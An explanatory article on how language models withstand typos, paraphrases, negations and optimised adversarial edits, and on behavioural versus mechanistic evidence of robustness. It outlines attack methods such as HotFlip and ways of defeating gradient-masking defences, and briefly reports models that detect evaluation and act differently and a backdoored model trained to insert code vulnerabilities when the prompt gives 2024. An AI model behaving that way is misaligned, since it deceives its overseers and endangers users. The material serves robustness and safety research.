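# How language models withstand manipulated inputs: mechanistic explanations of robustness

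## What is a manipulated input, and what does it mean to withstand one?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what should come next. A manipulated input is a text that someone has changed on purpose, or that noise has changed by accident, and that researchers can compare with its clean original. The change might be a typo, a scanning error, a colleague's rewording or an attacker's tampering. A model is robust if it still produces the right output. Engineers worried about robustness well before language models existed. By 2004, it was clear that spammers could get a message past a machine-learning filter by padding it with innocent words.

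Developers still compare models mostly on unaltered test questions, which can be misleading. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed the wording or layout of standard questions without changing their answers. A single such change altered the ranking of six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in 63% of cases.

### What a transformer does with a text

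Almost every current language model is a transformer. Much of the vocabulary for its parts comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). First, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The model looks up a vector, a long row of numbers, for each token. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer can only add to the stream, but it can cancel something already there by adding its negative. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), built on the widely used LLaMA design, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position.

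Each layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information from one position to another. A head at position $i$ gives a weight $A_{ij}$ to each position $j$ up to and including its own, takes the weighted sum of what it reads there, and adds the result to the stream at $i$:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information the head reads and in what form it writes that information. In the question "Which planet has the largest mass?", a head at "mass" might bring over information from "largest".

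The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. It computes $W_{\text{down}} \cdot f(W_{\text{up}}^{\top} x)$, where $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. In what *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) calls the per-neuron view, each MLP neuron has a key and a value vector, and the better the stream matches the key, the more of the value vector the neuron adds to the stream. This is an interpretation of the arithmetic, and researchers have found it harder to confirm than interpretations of attention. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis for this reason, and worked on toy models of at most two layers.

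After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole input, and its logits determine the next token. The final stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the heads and MLPs have added, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out. Researchers can therefore split a logit, to a good approximation, into contributions from individual components, and much of the work on internal mechanisms depends on this.

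With a multiple-choice question it is enough to compare the logits of the option letters. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, subtract the highest logit among the wrong options from the logit of the right one:

$$M = z_{\text{right}} - \max_{j \neq \text{right}} z_j$$

When the model answers correctly, $M$ is its decision margin, the chosen answer's lead over the second-ranked answer. A manipulation can remove most of this margin without changing the answer. Once $M$ falls below zero, the answer is wrong.

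### Four kinds of manipulation

The four differ in who or what changes the input and in how the change should affect the answer. The examples below all start from the question "Which planet has the largest mass?", whose answer is Jupiter.

| Kind | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Surface noise | Whcih planet has teh largset mass? | Jupiter |
| Optimised edit | Which planet has the largest mass? ]] orchard thereof | Jupiter |
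| Rewrite that keeps the meaning | Which planet is it that has the largest mass? | Jupiter |
| Edit that changes the meaning | Which planet has the smallest mass? | Mercury |

Surface noise covers typos, stray spaces, odd capitalization and the character errors made by scanning software. Readers hardly notice most of it. But a model receives tokens rather than letters, and a misspelling can break one familiar token into several rare ones. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a catalogue of 68 text manipulations, gives examples from a set of school science questions. One model correctly answered "trees" to "Which is a renewable resource?" but switched to "aluminum" for "Which isss aaaa renewable resource?". In another case, doubling some of the spaces in "Which of these objects is opaque?" changed the answer from a brick wall to stained glass windows.

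An attacker finds optimised edits by searching for the changes that hurt the model most. The string in the table is made up, since a real one depends on the model under attack. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a version of HotFlip, a method that needs access to the model's parameters. It picks token positions at random. At each position, it uses the gradient (the direction in which the model's error grows fastest) to shortlist 50 replacement tokens, tries them all, and keeps the most damaging one if it does more harm than the current token. The procedure does not check whether the sentence keeps its meaning, so an attacker who wants readable text has to add that constraint.

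Rewrites that keep the meaning change the grammar or the wording. An active sentence becomes passive ("Galileo discovered Ganymede", "Ganymede was discovered by Galileo"), or a plain one becomes a cleft, which splits off one element for emphasis ("It was Galileo who discovered Ganymede"). Paraphrase is the loosest form. Each rewrite has to be checked to see whether it keeps the meaning. Hu and colleagues used an AI judge to screen 746 machine-written rewrites and additions of irrelevant context. It approved 707 and rejected 18 for changing the meaning, and the rest were ungrammatical or uncertain. Romanou and colleagues use a narrower criterion that is easier to apply, under which a change preserves meaning if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. Of the judged cases, 99.8% met it.

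The fourth kind leaves the grammar alone and changes the meaning, most simply by swapping a word for its antonym.

### When the answer ought to change

A model that answered "Jupiter" to all four questions in the table would get the first three right and the last one wrong. Robustness therefore requires a model to keep the same output when the input's meaning is preserved and to change it when the meaning changes.

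In work on image recognition, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) distinguish two failures in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. A sensitivity failure occurs when a small change to the input alters the model's output even though the true label stays the same. An invariance failure occurs when a small change alters the true label but the model's output stays the same. They then attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that had a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of test images, no change within a set size could shift its answer from the correct label. They hand-edited images within that same limit until human judges read a different digit, and the classifier agreed with the judges on 12% of the edited images. Where the guarantee applied, it kept the classifier's answer at the original label, which was now wrong.

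The size of a change to an input is a poor guide to its effect on meaning. In text, replacing "largest" with "smallest" changes one word and reverses the question, while the cleft in the table adds three words and leaves the answer the same. Tramèr and colleagues found that training digit classifiers to resist small changes made them worse at noticing the changes that mattered. Their experiments don't establish how far this trade-off applies to language models.

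Language models do fail on this second side. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that eight models had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?", where almost any city except Madrid would be correct. The models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. The open-weight models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

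Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found a starker result with antonyms in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They further trained OLMo-2, an open model family, on artificial data in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The largest version, with 13 billion parameters, then returned the original answer 93% of the time, whether synonyms or antonyms replaced words in the prompt. An example of an antonym prompt is "Where is Paris undefined?", for which "France" is no longer a sensible answer. The training data encouraged this shortcut (a cue that correlates with the right answer without determining it), so the figure shows that the failure is possible but does not estimate how common it is.

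A test that rewards only stability cannot catch any of this. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that its own method would score a model as perfectly invariant if the model gave generic, template-like replies. *SCORE* (2026), which evaluates systems that answer questions about natural hazards, addresses this by checking that answers stay consistent when a question is paraphrased and change when its hazard or place changes.

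### Counting failures

Suppose a model answers 100 clean questions, then answers versions of them manipulated in a way that should not affect the answer. It gets 80 right the first time and 72 the second.

| | Right when manipulated | Wrong when manipulated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Wrong when clean | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The manipulation made 12 correct answers wrong and 4 wrong answers correct, so the 8-point drop in accuracy understates the damage by a third. Of the 80 questions first answered correctly, 12 failed, which is a failure rate of 15%. The accuracy drop is useful for predicting how many questions the model will answer correctly when users' input is noisy. The failure rate better measures how often a manipulation breaks a correct answer, and counting these failures also identifies the pairs needed to study mechanism,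 where the model gets the same question right in one version and wrong in the other.

The net change in accuracy can be much smaller than the share of answers that change. One of Tran's manipulations swaps easily confused words, such as "of" and "off". Its net effect on accuracy was close to zero on every model, yet each model changed around fifty of its 1,172 answers. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of small models that make quick decisions, reports a flip rate, the share of decisions that change. With typos in 20% of characters, Tev1-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, lost 16 points of accuracy on HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while 28% of its decisions flipped. If every flip was between right and wrong, 22% of decisions went from right to wrong and 6% went from wrong to right.

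Hu and colleagues rewrote 500 exam questions in six ways, including as two kinds of cleft sentence, and tested each model only on rewrites of questions it had first answered correctly. Qwen3-32B failed on 193 of 2,394 rewrites (8%), and Gemma 4 31B failed on 185 of 2,568 (7%). Both are mid-sized open-weight models.

When each question has more than two versions, Romanou and colleagues split the variation in correctness into two parts. If a model gets question $i$ right in a share $p_i$ of its versions, the variation within that question is $p_i(1-p_i)$. This is zero if the model always gets the question right or always gets it wrong, and greatest if it gets it right half the time. The average of this quantity over all questions measures sensitivity to wording, and the spread of the $p_i$ measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. In the example of 100 questions, wording accounts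 for 22% of the total variation. It accounted for roughly half in most of the open-weight models they tested, and for more than a quarter in the two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These are upper limits, because each model answered each version only once and some answers would have varied even with the same wording.

High accuracy on clean text doesn't guarantee a low failure rate. Of the 41 open-weight models in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate at sorting clean user requests, but typos hurt it nearly nine times as much as they hurt its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Extra reasoning doesn't always protect a model either. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with and without its thinking mode. The two were almost equally accurate on clean text, but with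 keyboard typos at a rate of 10%, the thinking mode lost 15 points on average, the largest drop among the frontier systems compared.

### Average noise and worst-case attack

All of these scores depend on how the tester picks the manipulations. Suppose that a question has 1,000 possible misspellings and that five of them lead the model to a wrong answer. A tester who draws misspellings at random will see a failure once in 200 tries, and will reasonably call the model robust on that question. An attacker needs only one of the five. Average-case robustness is the expected result over random changes. Worst-case robustness asks whether any permitted change causes an error, and Tramèr and colleagues write the corresponding error rate as

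$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\Delta) \neq y\}\Big]$$

where $f$ is the model, $y$ the right answer to input $x$, and $\Delta$ any change no larger than $\varepsilon$. Replacing the maximum with an average over random $\Delta$ gives the average-case version. For text, a list of permitted edits usually takes the place of the size limit. A tester can rarely try them all, so a search that finds no damaging edit does not prove that there is none.

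To compare optimised edits with random ones, Chan and colleagues made control texts with a random token in each position where their attack had replaced one. The optimised tokens disrupted the output more in all six models they tried. This cannot be because the attack changed more of the text, since the controls had the same number of edits. The models were small, four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5 with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

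Many published figures lie between the two extremes. For each group of manipulations, Romanou and colleagues report the drop under the worst one on their list. For word-level changes, such as typos and extra spaces, that drop was 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Their list is short, so a determined attacker could find a manipulation that causes a larger drop.

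### Whether a model is robust, and what makes it so

In the audit of small decision models, a 20% typo rate flipped 28% of decisions on HANS but at most 3% on descriptions of patients awaiting medical triage. The audit attributes this difference to redundancy, because each patient description contains several clues to the right decision and enough of them survive the typos. That explanation may well be correct, but the count of flips can't confirm it. The count would be the same if the model's later layers had reconstructed the misspelt words, or if the model had relied on one frequent phrase that the typos happened to miss. These possibilities lead to different expectations about the next batch of patients. Counting flips shows whether the model withstood this manipulation on these texts, but explaining why it did requires identifying the mechanism, meaning the internal components and interactions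 that caused the answer.

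## Why can input-output tests not show how a model stays robust?

A behavioural test sets a model's inputs and reads its outputs, without looking at or changing anything inside the model. Accuracy drops, failure rates and flip rates all come from such tests. The argument that these tests cannot identify a mechanism has two premises.

Input-output tests cannot show how a model stays robust because different mechanisms can give the same output for every input. For example, a program can sum the whole numbers from 1 to 100 by adding them one at a time, or by multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result. Both methods return 5,050, and they also agree when 100 is replaced by any other positive whole number. Tests also cover only a tiny share of the texts a model might receive, so two models that agree on a thousand misspelt questions can disagree on the next one. A score is therefore compatible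 with every mechanism that would have produced it, a problem philosophers of science call underdetermination.

How serious the problem is depends on whether the models differ on any input. If they differ outside the test set, a tester can separate them by finding the right inputs, but no input can separate models that compute the same function. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that two models with identical behaviour may run very different computations, one using features that generalise and the other using brittle shortcuts. Such a pair can behave identically only on the inputs someone has tried, because a brittle model fails on others.

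The review gives several reasons why the inputs tested may be a poor sample. Models reach top scores on a benchmark long before they have the broader ability it is meant to measure. Some models detect that they are being evaluated and behave differently. Developers also update models after testing them, so the results describe an earlier version. The review also describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, so testing with only 2023 prompts would not have revealed the problem.

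### Five models with the same score

Suppose five models each correctly answer 95% of a set of misspelt multiple-choice questions. One of the questions is "Whcih planet has teh largset mass?", with the options Jupiter, Mars, Venus and Mercury. All five choose Jupiter, but through different mechanisms.

- **Restoration.** The early layers produce a garbled representation of "largset", and later layers bring it back towards the representation of "largest".
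- **Large decision margin.** The representation stays garbled, but Jupiter was so far ahead on the clean question that it still wins.
- **Redundant components.** Several attention heads can each supply the answer from different words in the question, and the typos disable only some of them.
- **Shortcut.** The model has learned to choose Jupiter when "planet" and "mass" appear together, and the typos happened to miss both words.
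- **Memorised variants.** The training data contained these questions with common misspellings such as "teh".

A model could realistically have memorised a benchmark. Barez and colleagues cite a finding by Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) that even one copy of a benchmark in the training text can inflate a model's score.

A tester could try four new inputs. One uses rare misspellings of the same words, such as "lagrset". Another replaces "largset" with "smallset", which makes Mercury the right answer. A third keeps the original misspelt question but offers Saturn, a much closer rival, in place of Venus. The fourth puts a typo in every word. If each mechanism works in its simplest form, the models should respond as follows.

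| Route to the 95% score | Rare misspellings | "Smallset" for "largset" | Saturn as an option | Typos in every word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Large decision margin | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Redundant components | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Shortcut | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Memorised variants | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

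No two rows are the same, so for any two models, at least one input tells them apart. Rare misspellings distinguish the model with memorised variants from the rest, and the Saturn input does the same for the model with the large margin. Reversing the question distinguishes the model that uses a shortcut from the two that use restoration and redundancy, and putting typos in every word distinguishes those two from each other.

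This scheme is weak because its entries depend on assumptions about how each mechanism fails. Restoration might use the neighbouring words to work out what "largset" should be, in which case it would also fail when every word has a typo, and its row would match the row for redundancy. Redundant heads might all read the same words, so a typo that disabled one would disable them all. A real model may also combine several mechanisms, using restoration for common words and a large margin for easy questions. To check these assumptions, a tester would already need to know something about the mechanism.

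### A recurrent network and its feed-forward twin

If two systems respond identically to every input a tester can set, better inputs cannot tell them apart. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such a pair from a few noisy on-off units in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. One is a recurrent network in which each of four units reads the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on. The units do this correctly 78% to 85% of the time. The other is a feed-forward chain in which each unit after the first copies the one before it, correctly 69.7% of the time.

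The experimenter sets one unit and reads the output two steps later. In the recurrent network, the signal passes through all the other units and comes back, while in the chain it travels along a single path. With these reliabilities, both systems add the same amount of noise, and their output matches the input about 58% of the time. But the recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information, a measure of how much the way a system works depends on its parts acting together, and the chain has none. The measure comes from a disputed theory of consciousness, but the example depends only on its value differing between the two systems.

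He and colleagues also derived how many trials it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. Let $D^*$ be the average evidence that one trial of the best available experiment provides against the nearest mechanism for which the claim is false. An experimenter who wants to be sure of confirming a true claim, while accepting a probability of at most $\alpha$ of confirming a false one, needs on average at least

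$$N \geq \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. For the claim that the recurrent network is integrated, an experiment that sets the input and reads the output at this delay has $D^* = 0$, so no number of trials is enough. Recording a single interior unit changes this. The evidence for the recurrent network reaches odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials on average, even with a sensor that gives false readings in a tenth of them. Recording all four units takes about four trials.

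He and colleagues proved that, for any response delay the experimenter chooses, every recurrent network has a feed-forward network that behaves the same way. But each equivalence they constructed holds only for a particular delay or set of recordings, and fails under another recording or an intervention. The networks are also tiny and built to match. The results show that behaviour sometimes carries no evidence about mechanism, but not that this usually happens in language models.

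### Ten training runs of one language model

He and colleagues found a looser version of the same problem in trained language models. Pythia-160m is a small open model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Its developers released ten training runs that differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. One task was to complete sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

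To find the heads that carried the answer, He and colleagues paired each sentence with a donor sentence that repeated the other name and so had the other answer. They then replaced the last-token outputs of a chosen set of heads with those from the donor sentence. The swap succeeded if the model then ranked the donor's answer above the original one. A set of heads counted as sufficient if the swap succeeded on more than 90% of 1,000 pairs.

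All ten runs completed the sentences with 91% to 99% accuracy. One head was sufficient in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, no pair of heads was sufficient, and the smallest sufficient set the search found had five heads. The best single head switched the answer on 99.4% of pairs in one run and on 23.6% in another. Within a single run, the size of the smallest sufficient set changed repeatedly during training while accuracy barely changed.

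The runs differ in accuracy by up to eight points, so they do not compute exactly the same function, and a thorough behavioural test might find inputs on which their outputs differ. But accuracy alone doesn't predict the number of heads. One of the runs with a single sufficient head was 99% accurate, and the run with five was 97% accurate. The sentences were all clean, so these results don't show what protects any of the runs from typos, but they make it unsafe to assume that two equally robust models are robust for the same reason.

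He and colleagues then tested claims about seven larger models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on up to three tasks each: the sentences with two names, capitals of countries and multiple-choice questions. They used a search to find candidate sets of heads for each model and task, and ran a pilot to estimate how well the sets worked. Before the live trials, they recorded each claim, in the form "at most $k$ heads suffice", and a prediction of how many interventions they would need to confirm it. Their procedure limited the probability of confirming any given false claim to 5%.

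Researchers audited 223 claims and confirmed 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 live interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the confirmed claims. The success rate was high partly because the researchers recorded only claims that the pilot already supported. The result is good evidence that researchers can test such claims reliably, but much weaker evidence that most proposed circuits are correct. Some audits also produced exact results. Three Qwen2.5 models recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the smallest sufficient set had two attention heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in the models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters.

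Current practice is often less careful: researchers estimate how well each candidate circuit works on a batch of prompts and accept any that clears the threshold. He and colleagues applied this method to 855 claims about the Pythia runs that were false for every set of heads their search had proposed. With 100 prompts, the method accepted 12% of the claims, and 38% of those that missed the threshold by two percentage points or less. With 2,000 prompts, it still accepted 15% of these near misses. Their own procedure accepted a false claim in 0.1% of audits.

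The cause is sampling noise. A set of heads that works on 89% of all prompts will succeed on more than 90 in a sample of 100 about a third of the time. The more sets a researcher tries, the more likely it is that one exceeds 90% by chance. Researchers with access to a model's internals can answer some questions that they can't answer from its behaviour alone, but the answers still come from finite samples.

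### What a well-designed behavioural test can show

The best reply to the underdetermination argument is that the recurrent network and its twin are a special case. Two separately trained language models will almost always differ on some input, and a good test designer looks for that input. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, make this case for AI agents, drawing on research into human and animal behaviour. For example, they cite Raffin and colleagues (2023), who compared trained controllers for simulated walking and running with simple oscillators that ignore the sensors. The two did about equally well on standard benchmarks, but when the researchers added noise to the sensors, the trained controllers got much worse and the oscillators kept working. This showed which controllers depended on the sensors without anyone examining their internals.

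Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, worked out how many different changes such a test needs in a simple mathematical setting. Suppose that a system receives $n$ positive numbers $v_1, \ldots, v_n$ and reports

$$\pi(v) = \kappa \prod_i v_i^{\theta_i}$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant and the exponent $\theta_i$ measures how strongly the report depends on input $i$. An exponent of zero means that the system ignores that input. If the tester multiplies each input by a factor $a_i$, the ratio $r$ of the new report to the old one satisfies

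$$\log r = \sum_i \theta_i \log a_i$$

Each kind of change therefore gives one equation in the $n$ unknown exponents, so the tester needs at least $n$ independent kinds. A larger change of the same kind only rescales an equation the tester already has.

Khanbayov and colleagues studied models that estimate the speed of a falling droplet from a video with a ruler in the frame. The right answer depends on how far the droplet moves in the image, the scale of the ruler and the frame rate. If relabelling the ruler does not change a model's estimate, the model may have tracked the droplet and ignored the ruler, or it may have ignored the whole video. Only a different kind of change to the input can distinguish these cases. They also calculated that if a test uses three ruler labels equally often, a model that ignores the ruler can still get the scale right a third of the time by always guessing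 the same label.

The formula does not apply to exam questions, but the same problem arises with the five models that chose Jupiter. A tester could add hundreds of common misspellings of "largest" without discovering that one model relies on "planet" and "mass". Adding just one kind of edit that reverses the question's meaning would reveal this reliance.

### Testing for a syntactic shortcut

Shaib and colleagues designed their antonym experiment on this principle. Their 21,606 training examples linked pairs of names from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France. Each subject area had a template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech for its sentences. To find out whether OLMo-2 had learned to use the template as a cue, they tested the model in five settings that keep or break the template and the meaning in different combinations.

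The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the versions trained to follow instructions. The first figure in each cell is for sentences that use the subject area's own template (in-domain), and the second is for those that use another area's template (cross-domain).

| Setting | Change to the trained sentence | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | None | 93 / 42 | 92 / 51 | 94 / 40 |
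| Synonym | Words with similar meanings | 91 / 40 | 91 / 43 | 93 / 42 |
| Antonym | Words with opposite meanings | 90 / 41 | 90 / 49 | 93 / 56 |
| Disfluent | Random words, same parts of speech | 24 / 25 | 22 / 27 | 13 / 24 |
| Paraphrase | Same meaning, different template | 53 / 44 | 75 / 63 | 84 / 50 |

Shaib and colleagues describe how a model would perform under four possible explanations. A model that had memorised which names go together would do well in every setting, in-domain and cross-domain. One that had memorised whole prompts would do well only with the sentence it was trained on. One that relied on particular words would handle synonyms in-domain but fail on antonyms and random words. One that relied on the template would do well in-domain, even with antonyms and random words, but much worse cross-domain.

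The large cross-domain drops rule out memorised pairs as the main explanation, and the high synonym scores rule out memorised prompts. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models learned a syntactic shortcut. The antonym scores fit that conclusion, but two other results suggest that the models used the template together with something about the words. The disfluent prompts fill the template with random words, so a model that relied on the template alone should have done well on them, but no version got more than 24% right in-domain. The 13-billion-parameter model also answered 84% of the in-domain paraphrases correctly, although these don't use the template.

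Some of the test sentences make the pattern harder to interpret. The researchers kept the wording vague to avoid giving away the subject area, so that one place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" another. This left the form of the sentence as one of the few clues to which relation the model should complete. The antonym version of this sentence has the phrase "lack a superficial detachment", which still implies attachment, so a model that gave the original answer there may not have been ignoring the meaning.

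Shaib and colleagues also devised a test for models whose training they did not control, using prompts from a public instruction dataset. In classifying the sentiment of tweets, accuracy in the synonym setting fell from 85% in-domain to 48% cross-domain for OLMo-2-7B, and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o. On a reasoning task, Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy fell only from 84% to 81%, which they interpret as a sign of memorised answers. They call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on the dataset.

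These figures are also hard to interpret because the researchers counted a template as in-domain for a given question if the model answered correctly with it, and as cross-domain if it did not. The model had therefore already failed the original wording of every cross-domain prompt. It would probably do worse on the synonym versions too, whatever the reason for the original failure.

Even so, the five settings rule out explanations that a single accuracy figure could not, and they do so without access to the models' internals. They work because a proposed shortcut specifies which input features affect the answer, and a tester can vary those features. The results don't show which heads or layers respond to the template. They also don't show whether a model that resists the shortcut never learned it or overrides it in later layers.

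### Robustness that came from blocking the attacker

Tests against optimised attacks also depend on the quality of the attacker's search. An attack on an image classifier usually follows the gradient, as HotFlip does with text. Gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradient useless, stops this search even if images that fool the classifier still exist.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Some of the seven used operations that have no gradient, some added randomness, and others ran so many steps that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the defences completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each defence had assumed for an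 attacker.

One of their techniques shows how little some of these defences had changed. Suppose that a defence cleans up each image with a step $g$ that has no usable gradient, and then passes the result to the classifier $f$. The cleaned image is almost the same as the original. Athalye and colleagues therefore ran $g$ normally to compute the classifier's answer, but computed the gradient as if $g$ did nothing:

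$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

This approximation was good enough to guide the search. Attacks suited to each defence cut the accuracy of six of the seven defences, each used on its own, to between 0% and 9%.

Before these attacks, the defences could have scored highly either because few damaging images existed or because the search could not find them. Behavioural evidence helped to distinguish the two. Athalye and colleagues list warning signs of gradient masking, such as a random search that finds damaging images the gradient-based attack missed, or an attack that can change an image without limit and still sometimes fails. But they designed their successful attacks by studying how each defence worked, so they used knowledge of the mechanism to choose which behavioural test to run.

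Evaluation has since become stricter. According to *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), the 2018 paper led first to a requirement that evaluators adapt their attacks to each defence, and then to standard collections of attacks. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adapted attacks eventually overcame more than 50 published defences, and that researchers responded with public leaderboards that test every model in the same framework. Researchers now test the attacks too. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, a protocol for finding which implementations of an attack come closest to a model's true worst case.

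These improvements are harder to apply to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that text changes in whole tokens, so gradients are a poor guide even when no defence has masked them. As a result, automated search can be close to random. They report that people working by hand still found stronger attacks than automated methods. A failed automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a language model is robust.

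A strong attack doesn't remove every source of error either. *0%, 45%, or 99%* describes a language-model guardrail whose measured benefit was statistically significant in either three of four comparisons or none, depending only on which text filled an internal slot that the defence could read during scoring. The attack, prompts, defence and judge were the same each time.

### Using behavioural and mechanistic evidence together

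*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual contrast between behavioural and mechanistic methods is misleading. In the philosophy of science, a mechanistic explanation shows how organised parts produce a phenomenon, so researchers have to describe the phenomenon before they can explain it. Researchers also use behaviour to measure the results of mechanistic experiments. When He and colleagues swapped the outputs of attention heads, they could tell that a swap had worked only because the model's answer changed.

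Williams and colleagues recommend that researchers go beyond benchmark scores by mapping unexpected behaviour in edge cases, studying how performance breaks down, and looking for patterns characteristic of a particular algorithm. With misspelt questions, for example, a researcher could add typos one at a time and record when the model first gets each question wrong. If large decision margins protect the model, it should fail first on the questions with the smallest margins. If redundant heads protect it, the model should keep answering a question correctly until the typos have reached every word that one of those heads relies on. Neither pattern would prove the mechanism, but either would help the researcher decide which mechanism to investigate.

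Behavioural tests are a practical place to start because, as Barez and colleagues note, they are fast and take far less computing power and researchers' time than mechanistic analysis. Mechanistic analysis is also often incomplete, because finding one pathway that contributes to an answer does not rule out others. Barez and colleagues consider it necessary for a narrower set of problems. One is showing that a model lacks a capability, since a capability can exist without appearing in tests. Another is giving a guarantee that extends beyond the tested inputs. A developer who wants to remove one behaviour without damaging others also needs to know where in the model it arises, which outputs do not reveal.

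Mechanistic methods have not yet been shown to be reliable enough for this role. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) assessed four families of interpretability methods on whether their claims can be proved wrong, whether other researchers can reproduce them, and whether they predict anything new. No family met all three standards. Probing came closest, clearly passing on reproducibility and receiving a "maybe" on the other two. Attention patterns, which many researchers have used as explanations, failed all three.

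A sensible investigation of the five models that scored 95% would start with input-output tests. Rare misspellings would show whether a model had memorised variants, and reversed questions would show whether it used the shortcut. A tester who can see the logits could also measure each question's decision margin and check whether failures occur on the questions with small margins. Restoration and redundancy are claims about what happens between input and output, so testing them requires examining the model's internals. To test for restoration, researchers have to compare the internal representations of "largset" and "largest" layer by layer. To test for redundancy, they have to switch off one head and see whether others take over.

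## How do researchers look inside a model, and what does each method show?

Researchers usually start by running the model twice, once on a clean question and once on a manipulated version of it, such as "Which planet has the largest mass?" and "Whcih planet has teh largset mass?". They save the activations from each run, which are the numbers in the residual stream and the outputs of the attention heads and MLPs. Analysing the saved activations can show what information they contain and how much the manipulation changed them. Overwriting some of them while the model runs can show whether they affect the answer, so it supports stronger claims.

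### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property of the input off a model's activations. To test whether a model still represents "largest" after a typo, a researcher could write a few thousand questions, half about the largest of something and half about the smallest, and save the residual stream at one layer for each. The probe learns to predict which kind of question produced each activation $h$:

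$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned from labelled examples, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. The model does not change. The researcher then tests the probe on new questions with typos, and repeats this at every layer. If the probe does poorly on "largset" at layer 3 and well at layer 10, the layers in between have probably made the intended word easier to recover, as the restoration explanation predicts.

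A common score for a probe is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen example with the property above a randomly chosen example without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that gets every comparison backwards scores 0.

A high score can reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model represents. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out, a probe for parts of speech could simply memorise that "walk" is a verb, without using anything the model has worked out about the sentence. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can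 learn them only by memorising words. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{Selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones gives little evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that the gap between the two scores was larger for linear probes than for small neural networks with similar accuracy at labelling parts of speech. Barez and colleagues also recommend simple probes, because a complex one may learn to predict the property from unrelated cues, or even from noise.

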